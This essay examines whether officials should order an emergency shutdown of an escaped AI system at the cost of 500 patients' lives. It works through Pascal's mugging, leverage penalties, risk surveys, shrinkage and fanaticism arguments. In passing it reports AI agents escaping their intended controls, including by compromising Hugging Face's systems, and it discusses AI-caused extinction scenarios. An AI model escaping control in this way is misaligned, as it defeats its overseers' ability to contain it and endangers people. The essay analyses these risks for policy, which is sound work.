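Another defence assigns lower probabilities to higher stakes. The economist Robin Hanson suggested that positions of enormous influence must be rare. If one person controls the fate of a billion others, only about one in a billion people in that world has such control. Someone who knew nothing about their own place in the world should therefore start with about a one in a billion chance of being that person. Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty. In the Forum entry's formulation, the chance that someone can affect 10^n people is roughly 1 in 10^n.

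Under the leverage penalty, the mugger gains nothing by promising to save more lives, because the probability falls in proportion. But the offer is still worth about one life in expectation, a bargain at five dollars. Yudkowsky imagines a customer who haggles the mugger down to a penny for a five-hundredth as many lives and leaves satisfied. To avoid this, he combines the leverage penalty with the usual penalty for complexity.

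Here is how the leverage penalty would work for a shutdown. An official starts with a probability of 1/V that a decision about this AI system will settle the fate of V people. The evidence then multiplies that probability by some factor L. The expected number of lives saved is (L/V) × e × V, which is just L × e, so V has disappeared. With 500 deaths and e = 0.1, the rule favours a shutdown when L exceeds 5,000, whether V is 8 billion or 10^24. The official no longer needs to guess how many people will ever live, but does need to judge whether the evidence is 5,000 times more likely if the system is going to end humanity than if it isn't. (Yudkowsky allows for several people sharing responsibility, with a starting probability of up to 100/V. That would reduce the required factor to 50.)

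This solution assumes that officials know nothing about their own position, but they know a lot. Suppose V is 10^16. Only 8 billion of those people are alive now, so being alive today raises an official's chance of having such influence by a factor of about a million. If a thousand officials in the world can order major data centres to close, being one of them raises it by another factor of 8 million. Together, these facts shrink the penalty from 1 in 10^16 to about 1 in 1,000. The penalty only sets a ceiling on the probability, so a ceiling of 1 in 1,000 has no effect on an official considering a probability of 1 in 2 trillion.

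Yudkowsky reaches the same conclusion with larger numbers. If the future could hold 10^80 centuries of life, the starting probability that we are among the early humans who decide its fate is about 10^-68. But our ordinary observations are enough to overcome that improbability, because hardly anyone else in such a future would see what an early human sees. So the penalty works against a stranger's claim in an alley, where the victim has no evidence of being special, but it does little against an argument made to officials whose unusual power is publicly documented.

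The penalty can also be too strong. In *Pascal's Muggle*, a man refuses to pay a mugger who claims to be able to save a googolplex of lives. The mugger tears open the sky to prove it, and the man still refuses, because no experience that a human brain can have would overcome odds of a googolplex to one. A few days later, a colleague shows him simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the telescope data. He rejects those too, because they imply that humanity could have a googolplex of descendants, and he has ruled out ever being able to affect so many people.

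Officials who applied the penalty without taking into account facts about their own position would make a milder version of this mistake. If astronomers found that the Earth would stay habitable for ten times as long as previously thought, these officials would have to conclude that a recent AI incident was ten times less likely to be dangerous, even though the finding is not evidence about the AI system.

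At these stakes, though, evidence can still overcome the low starting probability. A probability of 1 in 10^16 is about the chance of one particular sequence of 53 coin tosses, and anyone who watches the tosses can become convinced that such a sequence occurred. Yudkowsky adds that someone who uses the penalty can still respond to the torn sky. If that sight is a billion times more likely when the mugger is honest, paying saves a billion lives in expectation, however many the mugger has promised to save. It seems right that the response depends on the evidence rather than on the size of the promise.

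Even so, Yudkowsky finds it odd to pay while still almost certain that the mugger is lying, and describes the problem as open. The 2017 reply calls the penalty a crude hack because it changes beliefs about the world to fix a decision rule. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* is more favorable to extreme confidence that muggers are lying. But it accepts that lower starting probabilities would not rule out every reckless gamble, and that evidence might overturn them.

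### Mugger and Moonshot

If the leverage penalty doesn't restrain the official, another feature of the mugging may explain why we refuse to pay. Kaczmarek's unpublished manuscript *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger* compares two requests for pocket change. In Mugger, a shifty man promises to cast a spell that will save a quadrillion people in another dimension. In Moonshot, a warlord is withholding medicine from millions of children and promises to release it if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn seven days from now. Kaczmarek stipulates that the two offers have the same expected value, but thinks most people would refuse the man and pay the warlord.

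If that is right, the small probability can't be what is wrong with Mugger, since the probability in Moonshot is small too. Kaczmarek's explanation is that snow in Los Angeles would be surprising but would fit our understanding of the world, whereas the spell would force us to abandon that understanding.

Kaczmarek first tries to measure how far each possibility lies from our picture of the world, so that we may ignore anything beyond a cut-off. This fails when we are unsure which picture is right. In one example, someone has 49 per cent confidence in each of two theories and 2 per cent in a third, and each theory predicts a different event. The third theory's event lies at a moderate distance from both others, so its average distance is about 98, while theirs is about 102. With a cut-off of 100, one could ignore two events that are 98 per cent likely between them and treat the 2 per cent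 event as certain.

The revised principle uses probability again, but applies it to theories. An outcome is outlandish if it could happen only under theories of the world that together deserve hardly any confidence, and a rational person may ignore outlandish outcomes. Ten heads in a row are improbable but not outlandish, because our ordinary understanding of coins allows for them.

Kaczmarek applies this principle to fanaticism, the view that any sure good, however large, is worse than a non-zero chance, however small, of some large enough good. Fanatics usually look like ideal victims for a mugger. Kaczmarek argues that the principle lets them accept Moonshot and still refuse Mugger, because a mugger who keeps raising the promise eventually promises a fantasy, which fanatics may ignore. Some formal arguments for fanaticism do not depend on this point, but if Kaczmarek is right, the embarrassment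 of paying muggers is not a reason to reject fanaticism.

The principle has problems, some of which Kaczmarek admits. It permits people to ignore outlandish outcomes but doesn't require them to, so someone facing two equally unlikely outlandish bets, one with twice the reward, could ignore the better one and choose the worse. Requiring people to ignore both would fix this, but Kaczmarek hesitates to call every such bet irrational. The principle also doesn't protect against ordinary lies, since the warlord might dump the medicine in the sea even if it snows.

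Whether an AI catastrophe is outlandish depends on whether the official doubts the theories that make it possible or doubts that this particular system will cause it. Suppose p is 1 in 2 trillion. One official might give a 10 per cent chance to theories on which AI systems can overpower humanity, and a 1 in 200 billion chance that this system will do so if those theories are true. This official's case is like Moonshot. Another might give the theories only a 1 in 2 trillion chance of being true, but be nearly sure that this system would end humanity if they were. For this official, the catastrophe is as outlandish as the spell. Both have the same p, so the expected-value rule gives the same result for both, but Kaczmarek's principle allows only the second to ignore the risk.

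The first official seems closer to the real situation. Software that copies itself requires no magic, and AI agents have already escaped their intended controls, as when they compromised Hugging Face's systems. Kaczmarek's principle therefore helps critics of the shutdown argument less than they might hope. It lets officials dismiss a threat from another dimension, but they must still include an improbable threat from a real AI system in the expected-value calculation, where a large V can outweigh the patients.

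But part of Moonshot's appeal is that it costs very little money. If the warlord instead demanded the deaths of 500 hospital patients, many people who would have played the original game would presumably refuse, even though the chance of snow would be the same.

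## How likely the catastrophe is, and how far to trust the estimate

The comparison with Pascal's mugging matters only if the chance of catastrophe is tiny. Many AI researchers put the chance of catastrophe from AI in general at several per cent or more, but an official deciding whether to close a data centre needs the probability for one AI system on one day, which could be far smaller.

### Three probabilities

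Arguments about a shutdown can involve three different probabilities:

- the overall risk, meaning the probability that AI ever causes a catastrophe;
- p, the probability that this incident leads to one if officials leave the system running;
- the difference made, p × e, which is how much the shutdown lowers the probability of catastrophe.

Survey estimates are usually of the overall risk from AI. An official who used a survey figure of 5 per cent as p in the running example would expect the shutdown to save 40 million lives, which makes 500 deaths look trivial. That calculation would be right only if this one incident accounted for all the risk from AI.

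Suppose instead that AI has a 5 per cent chance of ever killing everyone, and that the catastrophe, if it comes, will begin with one of 10,000 incidents that all look equally alarming at the time. On average, p is then 5 in a million. The shutdown removes a tenth of that risk, or 1 in 2 million. It still passes the expected-value test, because it saves 4,000 lives in expectation and kills 500 people. It fails the test if there are more than 80,000 such incidents. With a million, p falls to 1 in 20 million and the reduction in risk to 1 in 200 million, so the shutdown saves only 40 lives in expectation.

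Nobody knows how many incidents there will be, and the number depends on what counts as one. A company might pause suspicious agents every day, but an AI system that keeps restarting on servers shared with hospitals should be much rarer. Some catastrophes might also happen without any incident that officials could respond to, for example if people gradually handed control to AI systems. If such catastrophes make up half of the overall risk, each value of p in the example halves.

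Evidence about the incident can move p far from this average. Suppose officials think an alarm like this one has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a real escape, and that a real escape has a one in a million chance of ending in catastrophe, so p is one in a billion. If they then confirm the escape from logs, p rises to one in a million, and the expected number of lives saved rises from less than one to 800.

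AI agents have compromised Hugging Face's systems, so a report of an escape is no longer far-fetched. But that incident is much weaker evidence about whether an escaped system could kill everyone, or would try to.

### What researchers and forecasters estimate

The figure of 5 per cent comes from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. Some of them estimated how likely AI is to lead one day to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The 1,321 responses had a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which adapted the question for an audience at Harvard.

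The question sets no deadline. It also covers futures in which people permanently lose power but stay alive, so multiplying the answer by 8 billion deaths exaggerates what the researchers were predicting. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the result by noting that four versions of the question got similar answers, with a median of 10 per cent for one and 5 per cent for the others. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises the framing and complains that speculative scenarios draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination.

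Estimates depend heavily on who is asked. The Harvard audience had come to a public event about AI risk, and their mean estimate before it started was 50.5 per cent. The study attributes the gap with the original survey partly to self-selection, though the question also differed slightly and AI had advanced in the two years between them.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* contains the most recent forecasts, from a panel surveyed between 19 May and 10 June 2026. It defines a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. If AI progresses slowly and is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert puts the probability of an AI-related catastrophe at 0.08 per cent by 2030, 1 per cent by 2050 and 2 per cent by 2100. If AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030,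 those figures rise to 1, 5 and 10 per cent.

The institute had also run a forecasting tournament in late 2022 that asked about extinction by 2100. The participants included AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events such as elections and wars. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, report median estimates of 3 per cent for the AI experts and 0.38 per cent for the superforecasters.

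| Survey | Respondents | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | AI researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | 5% |
| Tournament, 2022 | AI experts | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI experts, assuming slow progress | Over 10% of people die, by 2100 | 2% |
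| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI experts, assuming rapid progress | Over 10% of people die, by 2100 | 10% |

Higher probability estimates often refer to milder catastrophes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks in late 2025. Assuming business as usual, they gave 18 of the risks more than a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030. Examples of such outcomes were more than a million deaths or more than 100 billion dollars in losses. With a million lives at stake and e = 0.1, the break-even probability for a shutdown that kills 500 people is 0.5 per cent, thousands of times higher than when everyone's life is at stake. An official who combines the experts' 10 per cent with a V of 8 billion is therefore applying the probability of a milder catastrophe to one that kills everyone.

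The 2026 panel also considered a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert thought this 62 per cent likely by 2050. But even if 50 deaths were certain, it would be absurd to prevent them with a shutdown that killed 500 patients.

Other polls measure attitudes, which are hard to turn into a value of p. O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers. According to Tech Brew (2025), 54 per cent saw more benefits than risks in AI and 9 per cent saw more risks, but the researchers answered in the summer of 2024, before reasoning models arrived. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping the development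 of the most advanced AI. Someone can think that AI will probably do more good than harm and still want to slow it down because of a 5 per cent chance of extinction.

Some researchers at AI companies give much higher numbers. In September 2026, after a colleague resigned over similar concerns, a leading Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10 per cent, according to *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (CBS News, 2026). In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Klainerman (2026) identifies the researcher as Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, and says the estimate covers the next decade. Klainerman also lists an estimate of about 50 per cent from Geoffrey Irving, with no date attached, and a reported 70 per cent within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, if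 there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. The AI researcher Paul Christiano gives no number but speaks of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

None of these figures is quite the probability of catastrophe if officials do nothing. Some members of the 2026 panel gave lower estimates because they expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. If forecasters expect governments to shut down dangerous systems, their estimates will be lower for that reason, so a government that cites them as grounds for inaction is misreading them.

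### Whether these risks are Pascalian

Defenders of work on AI risk often point out that an overall risk of 5 per cent is far larger than the mugger's one in 10 quadrillion. This doesn't settle whether the Pascalian objection applies to a single shutdown, where the relevant probability, p, could be one in a million or less. Some defenders also argue that even probabilities that small should be treated like any others.

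Wiblin, in *If elections aren’t a Pascal’s mugging, existential risk shouldn’t be either*, estimates that a volunteer in an American presidential campaign has between a 1 in 100,000 and a 1 in 10 million chance of changing the result. People disagree about whether volunteering is worth the effort, but Wiblin has never heard anyone dismiss it just because it offers a small chance of a large benefit. Wiblin guesses that a talented person who devoted a career to preventing a global catastrophe would have a chance of success only ten or a hundred times smaller than the volunteer's, with far more at stake.

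Airlines and pilots also routinely prepare for rare accidents, and nobody considers this a case of Pascal's mugging. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and engine failures cause a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. Airlines still make pilots practise for an engine failure in simulators, and pilots plan for one before each take-off.

A campaign volunteer's odds should be compared with the difference made by a shutdown. In the running example, where V counts only people alive today, that difference is 1 in 16 million at the break-even point, slightly below the bottom of Wiblin's range. A shutdown that passes the expected-value test therefore has odds not much worse than the volunteer's. When V is 10^16, the difference made at break-even is 1 in 20 trillion, which is 2 million times smaller than the volunteer's worst odds.

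The comparison is weaker in other respects. A volunteer who doesn't change the result has lost some weekends, and a pilot who never has an engine failure has spent a few days in a simulator, but a shutdown that prevents no catastrophe has still killed 500 people. The small probabilities in the everyday cases can also be estimated from past records. Election results give a rough idea of how often one vote or one campaigner could matter, and airlines have data on millions of flights.

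### The case against using the estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor think no estimate of extinction risk from AI is good enough to guide policy. A forecaster can try to convince a sceptic by citing similar past events, deriving the probability from a theory or appealing to personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that all three fail for AI.

Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from data on millions of drivers, but there are no past cases of AI causing human extinction. The proposed substitutes, such as the extinction of animal species or the industrial revolution, are little help in predicting whether people will lose control of a superintelligent machine. Theory is more useful for estimating the risk from asteroids, because astronomers have counted thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, and physicists can use data from nuclear tests to work out how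 much dust would darken the sky. The main unknowns for AI are future technology and how people will govern it, and there is no comparable model for either.

The estimate therefore rests on judgement, and forecasters disagree enormously. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of AI experts gave extinction by 2100 a probability between 0.25 and 12 per cent, while three quarters of the superforecasters said 1 per cent or less. Participants discussed their forecasts for months and could earn money by persuading others, but few changed their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger AI poses over the next century. The concerned group's estimate was 20 per cent and the sceptical group's was 0.12 per cent.

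Narayanan and Kapoor show that a good forecasting record is little help in deciding whose estimate to trust, because it reveals almost nothing about accuracy on rare events. They imagine two forecasters who predict events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both know the true probabilities, but one never gives a figure below 1 per cent, even for an event with a one in a million chance. It would take about a hundred million predictions under one standard scoring method, and about a trillion under another, to be 95 per cent sure that the better forecaster would come out ahead. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate every tiny risk by a factor of thousands and still have an excellent record.

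Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that most of the errors are overestimates. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. A common scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, which makes it safer to err on the high side. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge reasons for underestimation too, but find them less persuasive. They don't examine these reasons because they place the burden of proof on people who want to restrict others' freedom.

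They recommend that governments choose policies that suit a wide range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. An emergency shutdown that kills 500 patients fails this test badly. Their point about legitimacy also seems stronger here than in the cases they discuss, such as limits on releasing AI models openly. Officials who let patients die owe the families a better explanation than that a forecaster put the chance of catastrophe at one in a million.

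But a reader who commented on the essay pointed out that when nobody knows the risk, a policy should also work tolerably well if the risk turns out to be high, and leaving a dangerous system running would not. Narayanan and Kapoor are mainly concerned with long-term regulation, where a government can wait for better evidence. In the half hour after an alarm, waiting may be the most dangerous choice. *Big Bang, Low Bar* makes a similar point with the *Challenger* space shuttle, which NASA launched in 1986 despite warnings from Roger Boisjoly and other engineers, who also had no large statistical trials to cite. It argues that when doing nothing is just one of the options, decision-makers have to work with rough and disputed probabilities because they have nothing better.

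### Shrinking a rough estimate

One can keep a badly supported estimate but trust it less. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, illustrates this with restaurant reviews in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). Most people would put more faith in a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars than in one with three reviews averaging 5.

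BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers, calculates each beer's score as if it had ten extra reviews, all at the site's average score of 3.66. If the same formula and average applied to the restaurants, the one with three reviews would drop from 5 to 3.97, while the one with 200 would drop only from 4.75 to 4.70. This adjustment is called shrinkage. It moves an estimate towards what one expected beforehand, and moves it further when the estimate is less reliable.

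Karnofsky wants to treat estimates of how much good an action does in the same way. He assumes that prior expectations and the error in the estimate both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, worked out the mathematics. The adjusted estimate is an average of the prior expectation and the new estimate, each weighted by one over the square of its standard deviation.

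Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and someone produces an estimate X whose error also has a standard deviation of X. The prior then has a weight of 1 and the estimate a weight of 1/X², which gives

(0 × 1 + X × 1/X²) / (1 + 1/X²) = X/(1 + X²).

An estimate of 1 shrinks to 0.5, an estimate of 10 to about 0.1, and an estimate of 1,000 to about 0.001. For estimates above 1, the larger the estimate, the smaller the adjusted value. Karnofsky thinks this matches common sense about muggers, since a threat to harm one person deserves more weight than a threat to harm a hundred, and far more than a threat to harm an unimaginable number. Assuming that the mugger is 99.99 per cent likely to be wrong does not have this effect, because the mugger can cancel any fixed discount by making a larger threat.

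Suppose officials considering a shutdown start by expecting drastic emergency measures to save no lives on average, with a standard deviation of 1,000 lives. At a p of one in a million, the estimate in the running example is 800 lives saved. If the error in that estimate is also 800, it shrinks to 488, just short of the 500 deaths. If V is instead 10^16, the same p implies a billion lives saved, and if the error is also a billion, the estimate shrinks to a thousandth of one life. Like the leverage penalty, this shrinkage stops officials from justifying a shutdown just by choosing a larger V.

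But the result depends heavily on assuming a normal distribution, which treats extreme outcomes as practically impossible. With a standard deviation of 1,000 lives, a measure that saved 10,000 would be ten standard deviations from the mean and should never occur in the lifetime of the universe, yet vaccination campaigns have saved millions. The philosopher Toby Ord, replying beneath Karnofsky's post, agreed that rough estimates need adjusting but said that the normal and log-normal distributions were the wrong ones for Pascal's mugging.

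The results are very different under a heavy-tailed prior, such as the Cauchy distribution, which makes extreme values rare but much more likely than a bell curve does. If half of the Cauchy prior's probability lies within one unit of zero, an estimate of 10 with an error of 10 shrinks to about 0.9, compared with 0.1 under the normal prior. As X grows, the adjusted value levels off at about 0.95 instead of falling back towards zero. In the shutdown example, where one unit is 1,000 lives, the claimed billion lives would shrink to about 950, which is more than 500. With even heavier tails, the adjusted value can grow without limit as X does, so the mugger can again win by making the claim large enough.

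The choice of prior matters for fairly precise estimates too. An estimate of 10 with an error of 1 shrinks to 5 under the normal prior, but only to about 9.8 under the Cauchy prior. Someone with a heavy-tailed prior takes a surprising but careful measurement as a sign that the case really is exceptional.

Karnofsky's method therefore gives officials a good reason to doubt an extravagant estimate, but how much they should doubt it depends on the shape of the tail, and they have no long record of AI emergencies to learn that from. Karnofsky thinks formal calculation is usually impossible in practice, and relies on intuition supported by rules of thumb. One is to trust a conclusion more when several unrelated lines of analysis support it, because their errors are less likely to coincide. In an AI incident, officials could apply this by having two teams judge the danger separately, if there is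 time.

### Errors in reassuring calculations

Unlike shrinkage, which lowers a large estimate of benefit, another correction raises a small estimate of risk to allow for errors in the argument behind it. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) consider a scientific report that puts the probability of some catastrophe at one in a billion. That is the probability if the report's argument is sound, but the chance that the argument contains a mistake is probably far greater than one in a billion.

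Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose the calculated risk of a catastrophe is one in a billion, but the argument behind that figure has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. Suppose also that, if the argument is flawed, the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the risk, making the total about a thousand times the calculated figure.

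The chance of error may be higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model in which between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff give the wrong dose in roughly 1 to 2 per cent of drug administrations, even though they know a mistake could kill someone. An argument can also fail because its background theory is wrong, or because it uses a bad model based on a correct theory. Ord and colleagues suggest estimating the reliability of the theory, the model and the calculations separately and multiplying the results.

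When the calculated risk is one in a billion, an unknown error could mean that the true risk is much larger, but only very slightly smaller. For moderate probabilities, the error could just as easily go either way. Another worry is that officials could never rule anything out, because every argument might be flawed. Ord and colleagues answer that a second, independent argument helps. If each argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If the risk would still be 1 in 1,000 when both are flawed, this adds one in a billion to the calculated risk, for a total of about 2 in a billion.

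The correction can reverse the verdict on a shutdown. Suppose engineers conclude that an AI system cannot leave its data centre and put p at one in a billion. A shutdown would then save 0.8 lives in expectation, and there would be no case for it. But if the engineers' argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and p would be 1 in 1,000 in that case, the corrected p is about one in a million. A shutdown would then save about 800 lives in expectation, enough to justify it under the rule. If p would be only 1 in 10,000 when the engineers are wrong, the expected number falls to about 80, and the system should be left running under the same rule. Ord and colleagues admit that it is usually harder to estimate the risk if an argument is flawed than the chance that it is flawed.

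The same formula lowers very high estimates. Suppose officials receive a report that a system has a 50 per cent chance of ending humanity, and they think there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's reasoning is sound. If the danger is negligible when the reasoning is unsound, p falls to 1 in 2,000, but the shutdown would still save 400,000 lives in expectation.

Karnofsky objects to this kind of fixed discount. In the comments on his post, he told Ord that *Probing the Improbable* used one of the methods he had warned against. Ord replied that there were very good reasons for the paper not to use a normal or log-normal prior. Both want to adjust for unreliable arguments, but they disagree about how rare extreme cases are.

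### When the probability is a range

Officials who make both corrections could still be left without a number they believe. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* recommends more hesitation when the reasoning behind an action is less certain, even after someone has adjusted the probability for that doubt. The expected-value rule doesn't allow for this, because it treats a probability of one in a million the same whether it comes from a wild guess or a thousand experiments.

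Imprecise probabilities can represent the difference by replacing a single number with a range of values that the evidence does not exclude. Suppose officials can only say that p lies between one in a billion and 1 in 10,000. In the running example, the shutdown would then save between 0.8 and 80,000 lives in expectation, while 500 would be lost. The break-even probability of 1 in 1.6 million lies inside the range, so officials need a further rule to decide whether the shutdown is justified.

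| Rule | Calculation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down only if every value in the range favours it | At one in a billion, it saves 0.8 lives | Leave running |
| Choose the option with the better worst case | At 1 in 10,000, 720,500 expected deaths with a shutdown and 800,000 without | Shut down |
| Use the ordinary average of the two ends | p is about 1 in 20,000, which saves 40,000 lives | Shut down |
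| Use the geometric average of the two ends | p is about 1 in 3.2 million, which saves 253 lives | Leave running |

Each rule has a weakness. Requiring every value to favour a shutdown gives a veto to whoever proposes the lowest one, and it assumes that leaving the system running is the default. The worst-case rule uses only the top of the range, which gives an alarmist as much power as the first rule gives a sceptic. The ordinary average also depends almost entirely on the top. The geometric average, found by multiplying the two ends together and taking the square root, treats each factor of ten equally, so lowering the bottom of the range a hundredfold cuts the result tenfold.

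People who agree about the evidence could therefore still disagree about the shutdown. Better evidence would help if it narrowed the range enough to show whether p is above or below the break-even point of 1 in 1.6 million. That would be hard for engineers with half an hour to read logs.

When future generations are included, V is 10^16 and the break-even probability is 1 in 2 trillion. This is far below the bottom of the range, so all four rules favour a shutdown and the problem disappears. That isn't reassuring, because officials could block the result under the strictest rule by extending the range below 1 in 2 trillion, and they would have no evidence for or against doing so.

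## Fanaticism and the cost of rejecting it

Even if officials had much better evidence and knew that the probability of catastrophe was 1 in 2 trillion, they would still have to decide whether a chance that small could ever outweigh 500 patients. Fanatics think that any chance, however small, could do so if enough lives were at stake, and some of their arguments don't assume the expected-value rule.

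### The definition

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) compares a safe option, which gives some value v for certain, with a risky one, which gives a value V with probability ε and nothing otherwise. It defines fanaticism as the claim that for every ε above zero and every finite v, some finite V makes the risky option better.

Anyone who maximises expected value and puts no limit on value has to accept fanaticism. A probability ε of gaining V is worth ε × V, which exceeds a certain gain of v whenever V is greater than v/ε. In the shutdown case, v is the 500 patients who survive if the hospitals' computers stay on, and ε is the difference in probability that the shutdown makes, p × e. If V is 10^16 lives, the break-even difference is 1 in 20 trillion, and with no limit on value, a large enough V makes up for any smaller difference. But if nothing could be worth more than 8 billion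 lives, no chance below 1 in 16 million would outweigh 500 of them.

*On two arguments for fanaticism* (Russell, 2023) also defines a version of fanaticism for harms. On this version, for any finite loss and any non-zero probability, there is some larger finite loss such that accepting the smaller loss for certain is better than running that risk of the larger one. This describes a shutdown more directly, since officials would accept 500 deaths to avoid a small chance of many more.

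Less extreme precautions of this kind are familiar. Pilots practice for engine failures, and Russell adds the example of someone who misses her mother's birthday party because she has a slight cough and might give her grandfather COVID-19. Fanatics think no probability is too small for this kind of reasoning.

Most people think some probabilities are too small to act on, however high the stakes. Wilkinson shares this intuition but doesn't trust it, because people handle small probabilities badly. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in 1 million chance. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophic loss. These findings are a good reason to distrust anyone who dismisses a 1 per cent risk, but a weaker reason to distrust an official who takes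 1 per cent seriously and still won't act on a 1 in 20 trillion chance.

Kowalczyk, in *Saving Fanaticism*, gives a more charitable explanation of the intuition against fanaticism. Suppose an expert says that a donation has a 1 in 80 quadrillion chance of saving 100 quadrillion people, which is 1.25 lives in expectation. If the expert's probability could be off by just 1 in 100 quadrillion, the true expectation could be anywhere from 0.25 to 2.25 lives, and it is unclear whether the donation is better than saving one person for certain. So a sensible person could accept fanaticism and still doubt almost every fanatical recommendation.

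Another objection to fanaticism is that we only live once, so someone who takes gambles with a tiny chance of success will almost certainly never see one succeed. Wilkinson replies that how well the world goes depends on countless people's decisions, and that if enough of them take such gambles, some will succeed. This reply has the same weakness as the long-run argument for maximising expected value, because Earth could never go through enough shutdowns to make a success likely.

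### Trading probability for lives

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine that God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket with a 99.9 per cent chance of giving ten years, and then keeps offering further exchanges. Each one multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999, so each looks worth accepting. After 50,000 exchanges, the person dies that night, holding a ticket for 10^50,000 years that had less than one chance in 10^21 of working.

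This is the continuum argument for fanaticism. It doesn't require anyone to multiply probabilities by values. It needs only two assumptions:

- some large enough increase in a good always makes up for a slight, fixed percentage cut in its probability;
- if each option in a series is better than the one before, the last is better than the first.

The same series can start with the hospital patients. Suppose an official will accept half the probability in return for ten times as many lives. The official then prefers a 50 per cent chance of saving 5,000 people to saving 500 for certain, and a 25 per cent chance of saving 50,000 to a 50 per cent chance of saving 5,000. A little over seven such steps raise the number of lives from 500 to 8 billion and lower the probability to about 0.7 per cent. Another six raise the number to 10^16 and lower the probability to about 1 in 10,000.

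| Lives at stake | Smallest chance that outweighs 500 lives, if each tenfold gain may halve the probability | Smallest chance under the expected-value rule |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1 in 150 | 1 in 16 million |
| 10^16 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20 trillion |
| 10^24 | 1 in 2.6 million | 1 in 2 × 10^21 |
| 10^52 | 1 in 700 trillion | 1 in 2 × 10^49 |

The table gives the chance that the shutdown makes the difference. If the shutdown removes only a tenth of the risk, p has to be ten times the figure in the table. An official who trades at the halving rate and counts only people alive today would therefore need p to be about 7 per cent. With 10^16 lives at stake, p would still have to be about 1 in 1,000. To justify a shutdown when p is 1 in 2 trillion, nearly 10^47 lives would have to be at stake.

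So the continuum argument supports the shutdown calculation much less than it first appears to. It shows that some number of lives would be enough, but not that 8 billion or 10^16 would be. The devil's own rate is far more cautious, giving up only a thousandth of the probability for each tenfold gain in lives. At that rate, it takes nearly 700 exchanges to bring the chance down to a half, and the stakes are then about 10^695 lives, far more than Bostrom's 10^52. Anyone using this argument to defend an actual shutdown has to justify a particular rate of exchange, and the expected-value rule uses an unusually generous one, in which ten times the lives make up for cutting the probability to a tenth.

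An official might also accept every exchange down to a probability of 1 in 10,000 and refuse any below that. Wilkinson admits that this may look like a minor drawback of avoiding fanaticism, but offers further arguments that the drawbacks are more serious.

### Scale, ancient Egypt and the Indus Valley

Suppose an official won't give up 500 patients for a one in a million chance of saving other people, however many there are, but would give up one patient for the same chance of saving 10 billion people. Multiplying the lives on both sides by 500 turns the second trade into giving up 500 patients for a one in a million chance of saving 5 trillion people, which the official refuses to do. Accepting one trade and refusing the other violates Wilkinson's principle of scale independence, because the probabilities and the ratio of lives are the same in both.

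The official could be consistent by refusing to give up even one patient, or even one minute of a patient's life. But then there must be two probabilities between one in a million and certainty, as close together as we like, such that saving any number of lives at the lower probability is no better than providing the smallest benefit at the higher one. The official might have to hold, for example, that a 10 per cent chance of giving one patient an extra minute is at least as good as a 9.9999 per cent chance of saving everyone on Earth.

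It would be easier to give up scale independence than to accept that, and some people will not mind giving it up. Scaling up a disaster can change more than the number of deaths. If 500 people die, others remain to mourn them and rebuild, but nobody remains if everyone dies. Wilkinson assumes that only the total value of lives matters, which makes it hard to explain why the verdict should depend on scale.

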